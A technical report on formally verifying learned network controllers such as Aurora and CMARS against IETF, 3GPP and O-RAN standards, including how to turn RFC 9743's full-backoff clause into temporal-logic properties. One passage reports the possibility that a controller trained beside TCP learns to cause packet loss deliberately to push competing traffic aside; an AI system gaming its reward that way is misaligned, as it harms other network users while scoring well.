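# Verifying Learned Network Controllers Against Technical Standards

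## Learned network controllers, technical standards and verification

A learned network controller is a program that adjusts part of a communication network using a model, usually a neural network, that was fitted to data or trained by trial and error. Such programs set how fast a computer sends data, divide radio capacity among groups of mobile users, tilt antennas, and switch cells on and off. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for these jobs by hand.

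Networks also depend on technical standards, which are published documents that specify how equipment and software must or should behave so that products from different makers work together. An engineer can check hand-written rules against a standard line by line, but cannot read a neural network this way. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) call this opacity a major obstacle to using learned policies in real systems. One way to address this is formal verification, which either proves mathematically that a program has a stated property or finds a case in which it does not.

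### Control loops and learned policies

Most of these controllers work in a control loop. They measure the state of the network, act on it, and measure again. In congestion control, for example, a computer sending a large file across the internet adjusts how fast it sends. It cannot directly measure the capacity of the links along the way or how many other senders share them, so it uses acknowledgements from the receiver, which show how long packets take and what share of them are lost. If delay starts to climb, packets are probably queueing somewhere and the sender should slow down. If all packets arrive promptly, there may be room to speed up. The new rate then affects the delay and loss that the sender measures next.

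Packet loss is an ambiguous signal, because a packet may be lost when a queue overflows or when a phone passes from one base station to another. CUBIC, the hand-written algorithm that Linux uses by default, cuts its sending rate after any loss. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2019), CUBIC failed to fill a 30 Mbps link that dropped 1% of packets at random, while the paper's learned controller kept the link busy. The learned controller could do so because the rate of random loss stays the same at any sending rate, while loss from congestion grows as the sender speeds up.

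A controller's policy is the function that maps what it observes to the action it takes. When the policy is a neural network, that function is arithmetic arranged in layers. The first layer receives the measurements. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, very often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. In a toy network from Eliyahu and colleagues, one neuron computes *a* + 2*b* + 1 and another computes −5*a* + *b* + 2. When both inputs are 1, the sums are 4 and −2, so the neurons output 4 and 0. The last layer produces the action, such as a change of rate. The weights contain no line that corresponds to "slow down when delay rises", even if the network behaves that way.

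Reinforcement learning is a method for finding the weights when nobody can supply the right answer for each situation. The program tries actions in a network, usually a simulated one, and after each action receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A training algorithm then shifts the weights towards actions that bring higher rewards. Training aims to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σ γᵗ·rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step *t* and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Later rewards matter in a network because sending too fast brings high rewards until the queue overflows. Jay and colleagues found that training produced no useful policy with γ at 0, eventually reached a reasonable one with γ at 0.5, and quickly reached a good one with γ at 0.99.

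### Aurora, CMARS and Pensieve

Three learned controllers recur in the verification literature. Aurora, which Jay and colleagues built, does congestion control. It divides time into short intervals and computes three statistics for each: whether latency is rising or falling, how current latency compares with the lowest seen so far, and how many packets went out for each one acknowledged. From a short history of these its network produces a number *a*. If *a* is positive, Aurora multiplies the sending rate by 1 + 0.025*a*; if negative, it divides the rate by 1 − 0.025*a*. An output of 1 therefore raises the rate by 2.5%. The reward in training was

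10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss,

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of packets sent. On this scale ten more packets per second are worth a tenth of a second of latency, or five percentage points of loss. Those exchange rates were the designers' choice, made to suit the simulated links they trained on.

Aurora's reward formula has no term for other people's traffic. Aurora trained alone on simulated links, and Jay and colleagues acknowledge that it may treat competing senders unfairly. They add that a version trained alongside TCP, the internet's long-established transport protocol, might learn to cause packet loss on purpose so that TCP backs off and frees capacity. A controller can therefore earn a high reward and still behave unacceptably on a shared network, and standards mostly address how it behaves there.

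CMARS allocates radio capacity among network slices. A slice is a share of a mobile network that the operator reserves for users with similar needs, under a service-level agreement that states the performance they should get. According to *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil et al., 2026), CMARS takes in recent breaches of the agreement, signal quality, free capacity and demand from other slices. It then chooses how many resource blocks (the units of capacity a base station allocates) to give the slice. It is trained to use as few blocks as possible while still meeting the agreements.

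Pensieve is a video streaming controller, not network infrastructure. Before each video segment, typically four seconds long, it picks one of six bitrates from 300 to 4,300 kbps based on recent throughput and download times, the amount of video in the player's buffer and a few other inputs. This report includes it because it is a small, much-studied policy on which researchers, including Eliyahu et al. and Zangooei et al., test their verification tools.

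### O-RAN and its three timescales

Congestion control runs on the computers at the two ends of a connection. CMARS belongs to the radio access network (RAN), the base stations and related equipment that connect phones to the rest of a mobile network. Traditionally, a base station came from one supplier, and its optimisation software was closed to everyone else. O-RAN is an architecture with open interfaces that let one company's program take measurements from another company's radio equipment and request changes to its settings. These programs run on RAN intelligent controllers (RICs), and the types of program differ mainly in how fast they act.

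| Application | Where it runs | Time for one loop | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| rApp | Non-real-time RIC, within the operator's management system | Above 1 s | Set a load-balancing policy across many cells |
| xApp | Near-real-time RIC | 10 ms to 1 s | Choose which cell takes over a moving user |
| dApp (proposed) | In or beside the radio node | Below 10 ms | Schedule users, manage radio beams |

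*Intelligence as a Founding Principle*, an account of the architecture by Chih-Lin I of China Mobile, Xu and colleagues (2026), uses an energy-saving example to show how the layers fit together. A large antenna array uses less power if part of it is off. An rApp works out how much of the array can be switched off while users still get the service they need, and the non-real-time RIC passes these limits down as a policy. An xApp uses current radio measurements to pick a configuration within the limits and requests the change. The radio node carries it out, and the operator compares energy use and service quality afterwards. This is convenient for a verifier because the limits already amount to a requirement on the xApp.

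The base station's own software makes the fastest decisions, such as which user gets the next time slot, because a round trip to an outside controller can take longer than the slot allows. *dApps* (2022) therefore proposed running small applications inside the radio nodes, and the O-RAN Alliance's research group for next-generation networks has studied the idea since. dApps are not yet part of the standard. *SoK* (2026), a survey of decision engines in network control loops, places them outside the standardised two-tier hierarchy.

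### Who writes the standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes internet protocols in numbered documents called RFCs and is responsible for congestion control. 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards organisations, specifies mobile networks from the phone to the operator's core network. AT&T, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DOCOMO and Orange launched a newer body, the O-RAN Alliance, in 2018. It further splits the radio nodes that 3GPP defines and adds the RICs, the applications and the interfaces between them.

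O-RAN standardises the platform on which an rApp or xApp runs but leaves the algorithm inside to its supplier. A controller can therefore run in a thoroughly standardised environment without any clause specifying what it should decide.

### When a network is safety-relevant

A badly chosen sending rate usually causes nothing worse than a stuttering video, but errors affecting some other traffic can be more serious. Mobile networks carry emergency calls, and a controller that puts cells to sleep to save energy can remove the coverage that such a call needs. Railways use radio to send trains the limits of how far they may run. A train that receives nothing for a set time typically brakes, so a radio fault tends to cause delay rather than a collision. Electricity companies connect the protection relays at the two ends of a power line so that the relays can compare measurements and determine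 within a fraction of a second whether to disconnect the line. If messages arrive late, or take longer in one direction than in the other, the relays can act wrongly.

The high-risk category in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, might cover such cases. It applies to any AI system intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes public communications networks. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, part of the Act's explanatory text as reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity.

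An amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has since changed the definition and delayed the duties for this category by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market before that date comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

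Two of the new paragraphs affect network controllers in opposite ways. One excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or service efficiency, which describes most of what learned controllers do. The next puts back in scope any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists software that optimises a network or predicts its load as out of scope, and a system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as in scope. These examples rest on draft guidelines, and none of them deals with a radio controller on which emergency calls depend. On the wording alone, an energy-saving xApp looks exempt because of its purpose, but it might still be in scope if its failure could leave an area without coverage.

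### Verification, testing and conformance

Suppose an engineer wants Aurora never to cut its rate while latency is at its minimum and every packet arrives. The engineer can test this by running the controller in a number of such situations. Even if Aurora never cuts its rate in these tests, it may still do so in a situation that nobody tried. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore note that tests can expose flaws but cannot establish that there are none.

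Formal verification checks whether a property holds over a whole range of inputs at once, even when the range contains infinitely many. The tool returns either a proof that the property holds throughout the range or a counterexample, which is a specific input where it fails. Sometimes it runs out of time and returns neither. A proof covers only the range and property the engineer specified, so a policy that always gives the same answer would pass many sensible-looking checks even though it is useless.

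Conformance is agreement between a product's behaviour and what a standard requires. It can be examined by test or by proof, and the industry usually uses tests. The O-RAN Alliance's testing programme has 21 Open Testing and Integration Centres. A centre might connect a baseband unit and a radio unit from different suppliers and check that they work together over the standard interface. A controller can pass that kind of test with correctly formed messages and still leave a network slice without enough capacity. A proof, meanwhile, need not involve a standard. Zangooei and colleagues checked, among other things, that Pensieve does not choose a much lower bitrate when measured throughput rises. That property is an engineer's expectation of good behaviour and was not taken from a normative clause, which is a passage in a standard that states a requirement or recommendation.

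Some authors use "verification" more loosely. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to a decision tree that runs beside a learned xApp, predicts a user's slice from the user's measurements, and flags inconsistencies. The tree's predictions were correct 82% of the time for one controller and 91% for another. Such a monitor may well be useful to an operator, but it does not prove anything about the policy.

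### What runs in live networks

Open radio equipment is in commercial service: DISH built a new 5G network with it, and Vodafone added it to an existing one. There is much less public evidence of learned control running on that equipment. I et al. report that RICs already host rApps and xApps "in operator labs and research testbeds", which are not networks with paying customers. They also mention early adopters who used controllers to try to save energy, though these controllers may follow hand-written rules. The xApp that Soundrarajan et al. examined resets slice shares and scheduling every 250 milliseconds, and their data come from an emulated city. Researchers tested a full dApp implementation in 2025, and the Alliance's research group reported on a possible interface for dApps in 2026.

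Aurora is a research system too. Jay and colleagues trained it in a simulator, tested it over emulated links, and listed fairness and behaviour outside the training conditions among the problems to solve before adoption. Zangooei and colleagues analysed a version even further from deployment, retrained with ReLU in place of the original activation function, which many verification engines cannot handle. Their results on CMARS and Pensieve also concern research models and do not show how any operator's system behaves.

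Learned policies could nevertheless be in everyday use. Long before O-RAN, mobile networks were optimised automatically by functions that 3GPP specified and suppliers implemented in their base stations. The operator sets targets, and the supplier's software decides how to meet them. If a supplier has replaced some of that software's rules with a trained neural network, outsiders would have no easy way to tell, and without the weights they could not attempt a proof about its behaviour.

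## What standards fix about a controller's decisions and what they leave open

An engineer who has a controller's weights still needs a requirement to check them against. Most requirements in standards concern message formats, timers and measurements. Few specify what a learned controller should decide, such as how fast to send data or when to move a phone to another cell.

### Four kinds of clause

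Some normative clauses fix an output exactly. ETSI's *TS 138 331 V15.3.0* (2018), the European standards institute's edition of the 3GPP specification TS 38.331, has a formula for smoothing a 5G phone's signal measurements before the phone acts on them:

Fₙ = (1 − a) × Fₙ₋₁ + a × Mₙ, where a = 1/2^(k/4)

Mₙ is the latest measurement, Fₙ₋₁ the previous smoothed value, Fₙ the new one, and k a coefficient that the network sends to the phone. When k is 4, a is one half, so if the previous smoothed value was −100 dBm and the phone now measures −92 dBm, the new smoothed value must be −96 dBm. (dBm is a logarithmic unit of power, and −92 is a stronger signal than −100.) Anyone with the inputs can calculate the one correct value.

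Other clauses set a permitted range. A 5G cell can transmit several beams, and a phone may calculate the cell's strength by averaging the strongest ones. TS 38.331 lets the network set the maximum number of beams in that average, and the wording seems to let a phone average fewer. Some limits apply to the network instead. For example, it may configure at most one measurement in which a phone reports a neighbouring cell's global identity, so a program that configured measurements automatically would have to respect that limit.

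A clause can also name something to evaluate without fixing an acceptable result. *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* (Duke and Fairhurst, 2025) sets out how the IETF should evaluate new algorithms for controlling sending rates. Under one clause, the evaluation should explore how several senders using the proposed algorithm share a link's capacity, but the clause does not require equal shares or any other particular division.

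The remaining clauses leave the decision to the implementer, sometimes explicitly. ETSI's *TS 138 300 V18.6.0* (2025), the overall description of the 5G radio network, lists requests that a phone can send to its 5G base station (gNB), for instance to relieve overheating or to save power by using fewer carriers. It is then "up to the gNB whether to accommodate the request", so a learned controller that refused every such request would still comply.

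Some clauses are hard to classify. According to the same ETSI document, a base station gives emergency calls high priority and rejects them only under extreme load that may threaten its stability. This looks like a permitted range, and it matters for safety, but the clause gives no threshold for extreme load. An engineer would have to choose one before proving that a learned admission controller complies with the clause.

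A single procedure can also contain both exact and open clauses. The smoothing formula is exact, but TS 38.331 leaves the earlier filtering in the phone's radio hardware "implementation dependent". Two phones from different makers can therefore apply the formula correctly in the same place and still report different signal strengths. A proof that covers the formula for every sequence of inputs cannot show that the two phones will agree.

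### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

IETF documents indicate how binding a clause is with a few capitalised words, which they define by citing BCP 14 (RFCs 2119 and 8174). MUST marks an absolute requirement, and MUST NOT marks an absolute prohibition. SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a good reason in particular circumstances, after weighing the consequences. MAY marks an option that one product can include and another can omit. The words have these meanings only in capitals, so a lower-case "should" has its ordinary English meaning.

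A MUST about behaviour converts most directly into a property, because a single counterexample shows a breach. A counterexample to a SHOULD shows only that somebody has to justify the exception. Under the IETF's guidelines for congestion control, if a proposal does not meet a SHOULD criterion, the community MUST document whether that is acceptable. Nobody can violate a MAY, but engineers still have to read it, because a property that forbids what a MAY permits is wrong.

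3GPP instead writes its requirements with a lower-case "shall". Many procedures in TS 38.331 begin with "The UE shall", where UE (user equipment) means a phone or other device.

### RFC 9743 and congestion control

RFC 9743, the guidelines that Duke and Fairhurst edited, replaced a 2007 document written when TCP was the IETF's main concern. It applies to congestion control algorithms whose authors want the IETF to publish a specification. Duke and Fairhurst state that it sets no "hard-and-fast requirements" for an appropriate algorithm. It gives criteria for the authors and the IETF to weigh but, except where noted, no guidance on acceptable thresholds.

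Most of the capitalised keywords in RFC 9743, such as MUST, place requirements on people and documents rather than on the running program. For example, the community MUST consider the criteria, and a proposal MUST explain any departure from the IETF's earlier congestion control principles. A tool that analyses only the program therefore cannot check most of the MUSTs.

Several criteria do describe behaviour. The most important concerns congestion collapse, which occurs when senders fill a network with so many packets that it will later drop that little useful data arrives. An algorithm should either stop sending when the drop rate exceeds some threshold or include "full backoff". In full backoff the sender falls to one packet per round trip (the time for a packet to reach the receiver and its acknowledgement to return) and, if congestion persists, lengthens the gap between packets exponentially.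 Duke and Fairhurst call the requirement crucial in times of extreme and persistent congestion. Yet the "should" is in lower case, and the point at which backoff begins is specific to each algorithm.

The criterion on high packet loss is even looser. An algorithm needs to avoid causing excessive loss, and it should reduce its rate when loss is high. It need not respond to loss as existing standard algorithms do, so Aurora does not breach the criterion merely by not slowing down at 1% random loss, where CUBIC does. RFC 9743 also recommends evaluating algorithms on wireless paths where some losses come from the radio link rather than full queues. The first version of Google's BBR algorithm did fail the criterion, however. Aurora might not slow down enough at 10% or 30% loss, but RFC 9743 does not specify a loss rate at which an algorithm must slow down.

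Another criterion is that an evaluation MUST assess whether the algorithm could starve other traffic, including assurance that the sender backs off when it loses all feedback. A controller like Aurora needs acknowledgements to compute all three of its inputs. One is the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged, which has no finite value when none are acknowledged. The other two depend on latency, which the sender cannot measure without acknowledgements. The developer of the surrounding code therefore has to choose what to give the neural network or bypass it, and a proof about the neural network alone would not cover that choice.

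RFC 9743 also requires that a proposed algorithm be evaluated in competition with the IETF's standard algorithms, including CUBIC. The harms to look for include added latency, added packet loss and an unequal split of capacity. These tests address the gap in Aurora's training, which involved no competing senders. However, the results don't automatically pass or fail an algorithm. One that significantly harms standard traffic "might be suspect", and the community should take this into account. An algorithm does not have to be strictly friendly to CUBIC, and Duke and Fairhurst cite HighSpeed TCP, specified in an experimental RFC, as an algorithm that is not friendly to the older Reno algorithm in all environments.

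The document sets firmer requirements for the conditions an evaluation has to include. The evaluation MUST cover links with a simple first-in, first-out queue that drops packets when full, and it SHOULD span a representative range of bandwidths, delays and queue depths. The proposal MUST also be robust to path changes that occur as often as internet routes commonly change. An engineer can use this list directly to choose the range of inputs for a proof or test campaign. Duke and Fairhurst add that the representative values will change over time, so the range needs revisiting.

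An algorithm intended for general use that lacks evidence from internet-scale deployment MUST be submitted for Experimental status. Experimental algorithms SHOULD NOT be a default and SHOULD run only where someone is actively measuring them and can deactivate them at signs of pathological behaviour. For a learned controller, this implies a monitor and a safe fallback algorithm, and the operator would have to decide what counts as pathological.

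None of this binds a company that does not seek IETF approval. CUBIC appeared in a research paper in 2008 and became the Linux default. It was already carrying a significant fraction of internet traffic before anyone wrote it up as an IETF draft in 2015, and it became a proposed standard only in 2023. Duke and Fairhurst conclude from CUBIC and BBR that algorithms can be deployed without first being published as RFCs. A learned algorithm could spread the same way.

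### Event A3 and the handover decision

Handover, in which a phone moves from one cell to another during a connection, seems a better candidate for exact checking, because TS 38.331 contains formulas for it. The best known is measurement event A3, which occurs when a neighbouring cell becomes better than the phone's main serving cell by some margin. The entering condition is

Mn + Ofn + Ocn − Hys > Mp + Ofp + Ocp + Off

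The phone supplies the two measurements, and the network sets every other term. The last column gives values for a worked example.

| Term | Meaning | Set by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mn | Measured strength or quality of the neighbouring cell | Phone | −95 dBm |
| Ofn | Offset for the signals measured on the neighbour's frequency | Network | 0 dB |
| Ocn | Offset for that particular neighbouring cell | Network | 0 dB |
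| Hys | Hysteresis, a margin that stops the event from flickering on and off | Network | 1 dB |
| Mp | Measured strength or quality of the main serving cell | Phone | −100 dBm |
| Ofp | Offset for the signals measured on the serving cell's frequency | Network | 0 dB |
| Ocp | Offset for the serving cell | Network | 0 dB |
| Off | Offset for the event as a whole | Network | 3 dB |

The left side comes to −96 and the right side to −97, so the condition holds. With these settings a neighbour has to be more than 4 dB stronger than the serving cell. The leaving condition adds the hysteresis instead of subtracting it and reverses the inequality:

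Mn + Ofn + Ocn + Hys < Mp + Ofp + Ocp + Off

In the example, this happens only when the neighbour's lead falls below 2 dB. Nothing changes between 2 and 4 dB, so small signal fluctuations do not trigger repeated reports.

All the smoothed measurements that the phone takes during a period called the time-to-trigger, which the network also sets, have to meet the condition. The phone then starts the procedure for sending a measurement report. A tester who has the settings and the measurements can calculate whether a phone should have sent a report. 3GPP's *8.1.4 Handover*, part of the conformance tests for phones, reproduces the inequality for this purpose.

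But event A3 fixes when the phone reports, not when the network must hand it over. In 3GPP's *5.5 Measurements*, a later release of the same chapter, the reporting criterion only triggers the phone to send a report. Under the handover procedure in 3GPP's *38.300v19.3.0*, the current base station then decides based on the report and its own information about radio resources. That step contains no inequality, so a base station that receives a valid A3 report and keeps the phone has not violated the procedure. It may have a good reason, such as a neighbouring cell that is already full. ETSI's overall description also lists handover as a tool for balancing load, which can mean moving a phone to a cell where its signal is no better.

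Conditional handover gives the phone a larger role. The base station prepares one or more target cells in advance and sends the phone a criterion, which can be an A3 condition. The phone checks the criterion and moves when it is met, so in this case the formula determines when handover happens. Under the 3GPP procedure, the base station still decides whether to use conditional handover and sets the offsets.

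The standard therefore leaves open two ways for a learned controller to affect handover. It could decide what to do with a report, or tune the offsets that determine when reports arrive. Raising Ocn from 0 to 3 dB in the example lets the neighbour trigger a report with a lead of just over 1 dB, which tends to shift phones towards it. The controller chooses the 3 dB value, and the phone's response to it is exactly predictable. The specification leaves these choices open despite its detail; the October 2025 edition, ETSI's *5G; NR; Radio Resource Control (RRC); Protocol specification* (2025), runs to 1,824 pages.

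### What O-RAN specifies around an xApp

O-RAN allows this decision to be moved from the base station to an xApp. The xApp receives measurements over E2, the interface between the near-real-time controller and the radio nodes, and can send back a control message, such as a request to hand a particular phone over to a named cell. The O-RAN Alliance specifies the procedures on this interface, the message format, and the measurements and settings that messages can carry. It also publishes use cases, such as traffic steering, energy saving and service-level assurance for network slices, which describe the data an application needs and the order in which the components exchange it.

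These standards do not specify which cell the xApp should choose. An xApp that sends every phone in a district to one overloaded cell will pass an interface test if its messages are correctly formed. A test can confirm that a slice's share of resource blocks is a valid percentage, but not that the share is large enough.

The operator can narrow the choice by setting policies, such as the energy-saving limits on an antenna array. A separate interface, A1, carries these policies from the non-real-time controller to the near-real-time one. The Alliance specifies how to transmit them, and the operator decides what they contain. A verifier looking for a limit on an xApp's actions will often do better to ask the operator for its policies than to search the specifications. A property based on those policies applies only to that operator's network, and perhaps only until the next policy update.

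### Why standards bodies leave algorithms open

Standards leave some of a controller's decisions open partly for commercial reasons. A phone has to work with any base station, so manufacturers have to agree on the messages the two exchange. They do not have to agree on how a base station picks a cell or schedules its users, and suppliers compete on those decisions. The same suppliers send engineers to the meetings where 3GPP and the O-RAN Alliance write their specifications, and few would want to publish an algorithm that sets their equipment apart or to adopt a rival's.

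There is also a good technical argument against fixing one response for everyone, because it would make some networks perform worse. Duke and Fairhurst point out that the IETF's standard algorithms can perform poorly on high-speed networks, mobile and Wi-Fi links and long satellite paths, and for uses such as gaming and video calls. A data centre has delays below 2 milliseconds and one operator who can control every sender, so a rule that suits it may be wrong for a satellite link.

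A stricter standard could also preserve old mistakes. Reno and CUBIC speed up until the queue at the slowest link is full, which adds delay for everyone sharing the link when routers have very large buffers. The IETF's congestion control principles of 2000 did not cover this problem. If they had required every sender to respond to loss exactly as Reno did, an algorithm that slows down earlier, when delay starts to rise, would have violated them even though it was an improvement. They might also have ruled out Aurora, which takes changes in latency as an input.

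Strict rules might have achieved little anyway, since developers deployed CUBIC and BBR widely without waiting for the IETF. Duke and Fairhurst say they want to make it easier for people to bring new work to the IETF, and they ask contributors not to treat the criteria as a checklist to complete first. A published specification helps others understand an algorithm and suggest improvements, but developers who expect the IETF to reject their work can deploy it without publishing a specification.

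### What this costs a verifier

A verification tool can only check a property that is either true or false, and an open clause does not provide one. Suppose an engineer formalizes the criterion on congestion collapse as a requirement that the sender enter full backoff whenever loss stays above some level *L*. A controller that begins full backoff at 30% loss satisfies this requirement if *L* is 40% and violates it if *L* is 20%. Both levels are compatible with RFC 9743, so the verdict depends on which one the engineer picks.

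Criteria about other traffic are harder to check. Event A3 needs only two measurements and a handful of settings, but harm to a competing CUBIC sender depends on how that sender reacts over many round trips, how long the queue is, and when each sender started. A proof would need an environment model (a set of assumptions about the network) that covers all of these factors, and it would hold only when those assumptions do. RFC 9743 lists situations to consider but does not supply such a model.

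Where a standard leaves the decision open, the verifier has to take a requirement from a service-level agreement, an operator's policy, or an engineer's view of sensible behaviour. Zangooei and colleagues used the last of these for their property on Pensieve's bitrates. Such requirements can be better than those a global standard could offer, because an operator knows how its own cells behave at rush hour and can choose figures to match. But another operator may choose different figures, and a supplier selling to both may have to prove its controller correct against each set.

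For an algorithm meant for general internet use, RFC 9743 requires IETF consensus that it meets the criteria, and people reach that consensus by weighing studies and deployment data. A proof that a controller backs off at 30% loss could be strong evidence in that discussion, but it would not amount to conformance with the RFC.

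## Turning a clause of a standard into a property a machine can check

An engineer has to translate a standard's prose into formulas before a verification tool can check a controller against it. If the translation is wrong, the tool proves or refutes the wrong statement, and its output doesn't show the mistake. Translation takes six steps: isolating the clause, naming the quantities in it, fixing thresholds and time limits, stating assumptions about the network, choosing a logic, and having other people review the result. The full backoff clause of RFC 9743, which is meant to prevent congestion collapse, is a good example because it is very important and contains no numbers apart from "one packet".

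### Isolating the clause

The clause lets a sender either stop or eventually fall to one packet per round trip and then space its packets further and further apart. The property must accept either behavior. The engineer should also note beside the property that the clause is not a MUST, so a counterexample is only a reason to question the algorithm.

Neighbouring sentences can change what a clause permits. Duke and Fairhurst add that full backoff need not work exactly as it does in TCP, and that the clause does not rule out mechanisms that give senders with different round-trip times comparable capacity. For example, two senders with round trips of 10 and 100 milliseconds would send 100 and 10 packets per second at one packet per round trip. An algorithm that settled both at 50 packets per second would send five packets per round trip on the longer path, which would violate a strict limit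 of one. The engineer can write an exception, or keep the simple limit and note that the property is stricter than the text. The version developed here keeps the simple limit.

### Naming the quantities

The clause refers to a drop rate, a sending rate and a round-trip time. A sender cannot observe drops directly. Jay and colleagues define loss as the proportion of packets sent but not acknowledged, which also counts packets that arrived but whose acknowledgements were lost. The engineer must choose the period over which to calculate this proportion. For Aurora, the obvious period is the interval between two decisions, and the calculations below assume that this interval lasts one round trip.

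Round-trip time changes with congestion. A sender transmitting 10,000 packets per second over a 100-millisecond path sends 1,000 packets per round trip. If a growing queue stretches the round trip to 200 milliseconds, the sender sends 2,000 packets per round trip at the same rate. Using the lowest round-trip time measured so far prevents queue growth from inflating this number, though the RFC does not specify which round-trip time to use.

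"If the congestion persists" needs its own definition. Once a sender transmits only one packet per interval, its loss in that interval is either 0% or 100%, so a threshold such as 30% no longer separates mild congestion from severe. Congestion can instead be defined as persisting if the most recent packet went unacknowledged.

### Fixing thresholds and time limits

With these definitions, the engineer can write the property in words:

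*If loss stays at or above θ for k intervals, the rate falls to one packet per round trip within m intervals, and the gap between packets then grows exponentially while congestion lasts.*

The RFC supplies none of the three values, so the engineer has to choose them.

The threshold θ has to be high enough that ordinary radio losses don't trigger the property. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora with random loss of up to 5% and tested it at up to 8%, and they counted it as a strength that Aurora kept links nearly full at higher loss rates than CUBIC could. With θ at 3%, that behavior would violate the property. The number of intervals *k* should be large enough to ignore a brief burst of loss. The limit *m* sets how long the sender may take to slow down. A sender that halves its rate every round trip needs ten round trips to go from 1,000 packets to about one, so an engineer might allow 20.

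This reasoning could lead to θ = 30%, *k* = 10 and *m* = 20, but another engineer might prefer 50%, 10 and 300. To make "exponentially" checkable, the engineer must also choose the factor *b* by which each gap must exceed the one before. TCP doubles its retransmission timer after each timeout, but the RFC does not require that factor or specify another.

### Stating assumptions about the network

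A sender's rate affects the loss it experiences, so the property also needs a model of the environment. The simplest model has one sender on one link. If the link carries 100 packets per round trip and the sender transmits 1,000, it loses 90% of them once the queue is full. The loss falls as the sender slows down, and is under 30% below about 143 packets per round trip. In this model the congestion ends long before the sender reaches one packet per round trip, so a proof would not cover the situation the clause is meant for, where thousands of other senders keep the link full whatever this one does.

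A better model lets loss take any value from θ to 100% in each interval, regardless of the sender's rate. It covers the crowded link, along with many situations that may never occur, such as 90% loss with no increase in delay. Zangooei and colleagues point out that these extra combinations do not weaken a proof of safety, because a controller that is safe in all of them is safe in the realistic ones. The drawback is that the tool may return a counterexample that no real link would produce. The engineer can then narrow the permitted inputs and run the check again, but each narrowing adds an assumption to the eventual proof.

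### Writing the property in temporal logic

A property of a single decision needs only inequalities, which state that if the inputs lie in this range, the output lies in that one. Linear temporal logic is a common language for properties that span many decisions, as full backoff does. A formula is true or false of a run, which is a sequence of states, here one for each interval. This example needs only two operators. "Always P" means that P holds now and in every later state. "Eventually P" means that P holds now or in some later state.

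Let *n* be the number of consecutive intervals, up to the present one, in which loss was at least θ, and let *r* be the rate in packets per round trip. The arrow means "if … then". The most literal translation of "at some point" is

always [ n ≥ k → eventually (r ≤ 1) ]

This version is nearly useless in practice. A sender that takes a year to slow down satisfies it, and no test can refute it, because however long the test runs the sender might still slow down afterwards. Adding the time limit gives

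always [ n ≥ k → eventually≤m (r ≤ 1) ]

where "eventually≤m" means now or within the next *m* intervals. A second formula covers the growing gap:

always [ (r ≤ 1 and the last packet went unacknowledged) → next gap ≥ b × current gap ]

The time limit turns the formula from a liveness property into a safety property. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) distinguishes safety properties, under which a system never does something unwanted, from liveness properties, under which it eventually does something desirable. A finite run in which *m* intervals pass without full backoff is enough to refute the limited formula. No test can refute the unlimited formula, which is closest to the RFC's wording, so testing requires a value of *m* that the RFC does not specify.

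### Whether a 280-step descent conforms

Under Aurora's update rule, which divides the rate by 1 − α*a* for a negative action *a* (with α at 0.025), an action of −1 divides the rate by 1.025. The number of decisions needed to get from 1,000 packets per round trip to one is

ln 1000 / ln 1.025 = 6.908 / 0.02469 ≈ 280

The table shows the same calculation for other actions, assuming that the neural network gives the same output every time and that each decision takes 100 milliseconds.

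| Action *a* | Rate divided by | Decisions to reach one packet | Time | Packets sent on the way down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.0025 | 2,767 | 277 s | about 400,000 |
| −1 | 1.025 | 280 | 28 s | about 40,000 |
| −10 | 1.25 | 31 | 3.1 s | about 4,000 |
| −40 | 2 | 10 | 1 s | about 1,000 |

When *m* is 300, a controller that always outputs −1 satisfies the first formula. When *m* is 20, that controller violates the formula, and the neural network would have to output about −16.5 or lower to satisfy it. Jay and colleagues state no limit on *a*, so such an output is possible in principle.

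The slow descent arguably conforms to the RFC. The clause sets no deadline, and the mechanism is allowed to differ from TCP's. Even the second formula holds if *b* is no more than 1.025, because a gap that lengthens by 2.5% with each decision grows exponentially in the mathematical sense, although it takes 28 decisions to double.

The purpose of the clause supports the opposite conclusion. A sender offers little protection if it transmits another 40,000 packets into a collapsing network when one that halves its rate would transmit about 1,000. The phrase "include some notion of" full backoff also suggests a deliberate mechanism, while Aurora's rate would reach one packet only as a by-product of many small cuts. An IETF reviewer would have good reason to object, but the objection rests on the clause's purpose and on engineering judgement, so a tool cannot check for the problem until somebody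 has turned the objection into a value of *m*.

Aurora might not output −1 for 280 decisions in a row anyway. In training, it began each session sending at 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) reports that this led mostly to low congestion, and classes much heavier congestion and loss as outside Aurora's training conditions. Full backoff matters when congestion and loss are that heavy, so Aurora's training gives little reason to expect it to keep outputting −1 in those conditions.

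### What Aurora's neural network does not receive

The formulas refer to the rate *r*, but the rate is not among the neural network's three inputs. Jay and colleagues left out quantities that vary widely between connections so that the controller would work on links unlike those in training. The slides for their talk at ICML, a machine learning conference, list "scale-free observations" as a key design choice. A sender at 1,000 packets per round trip and a sender at two can therefore have identical inputs, and the neural network will then give both the same output.

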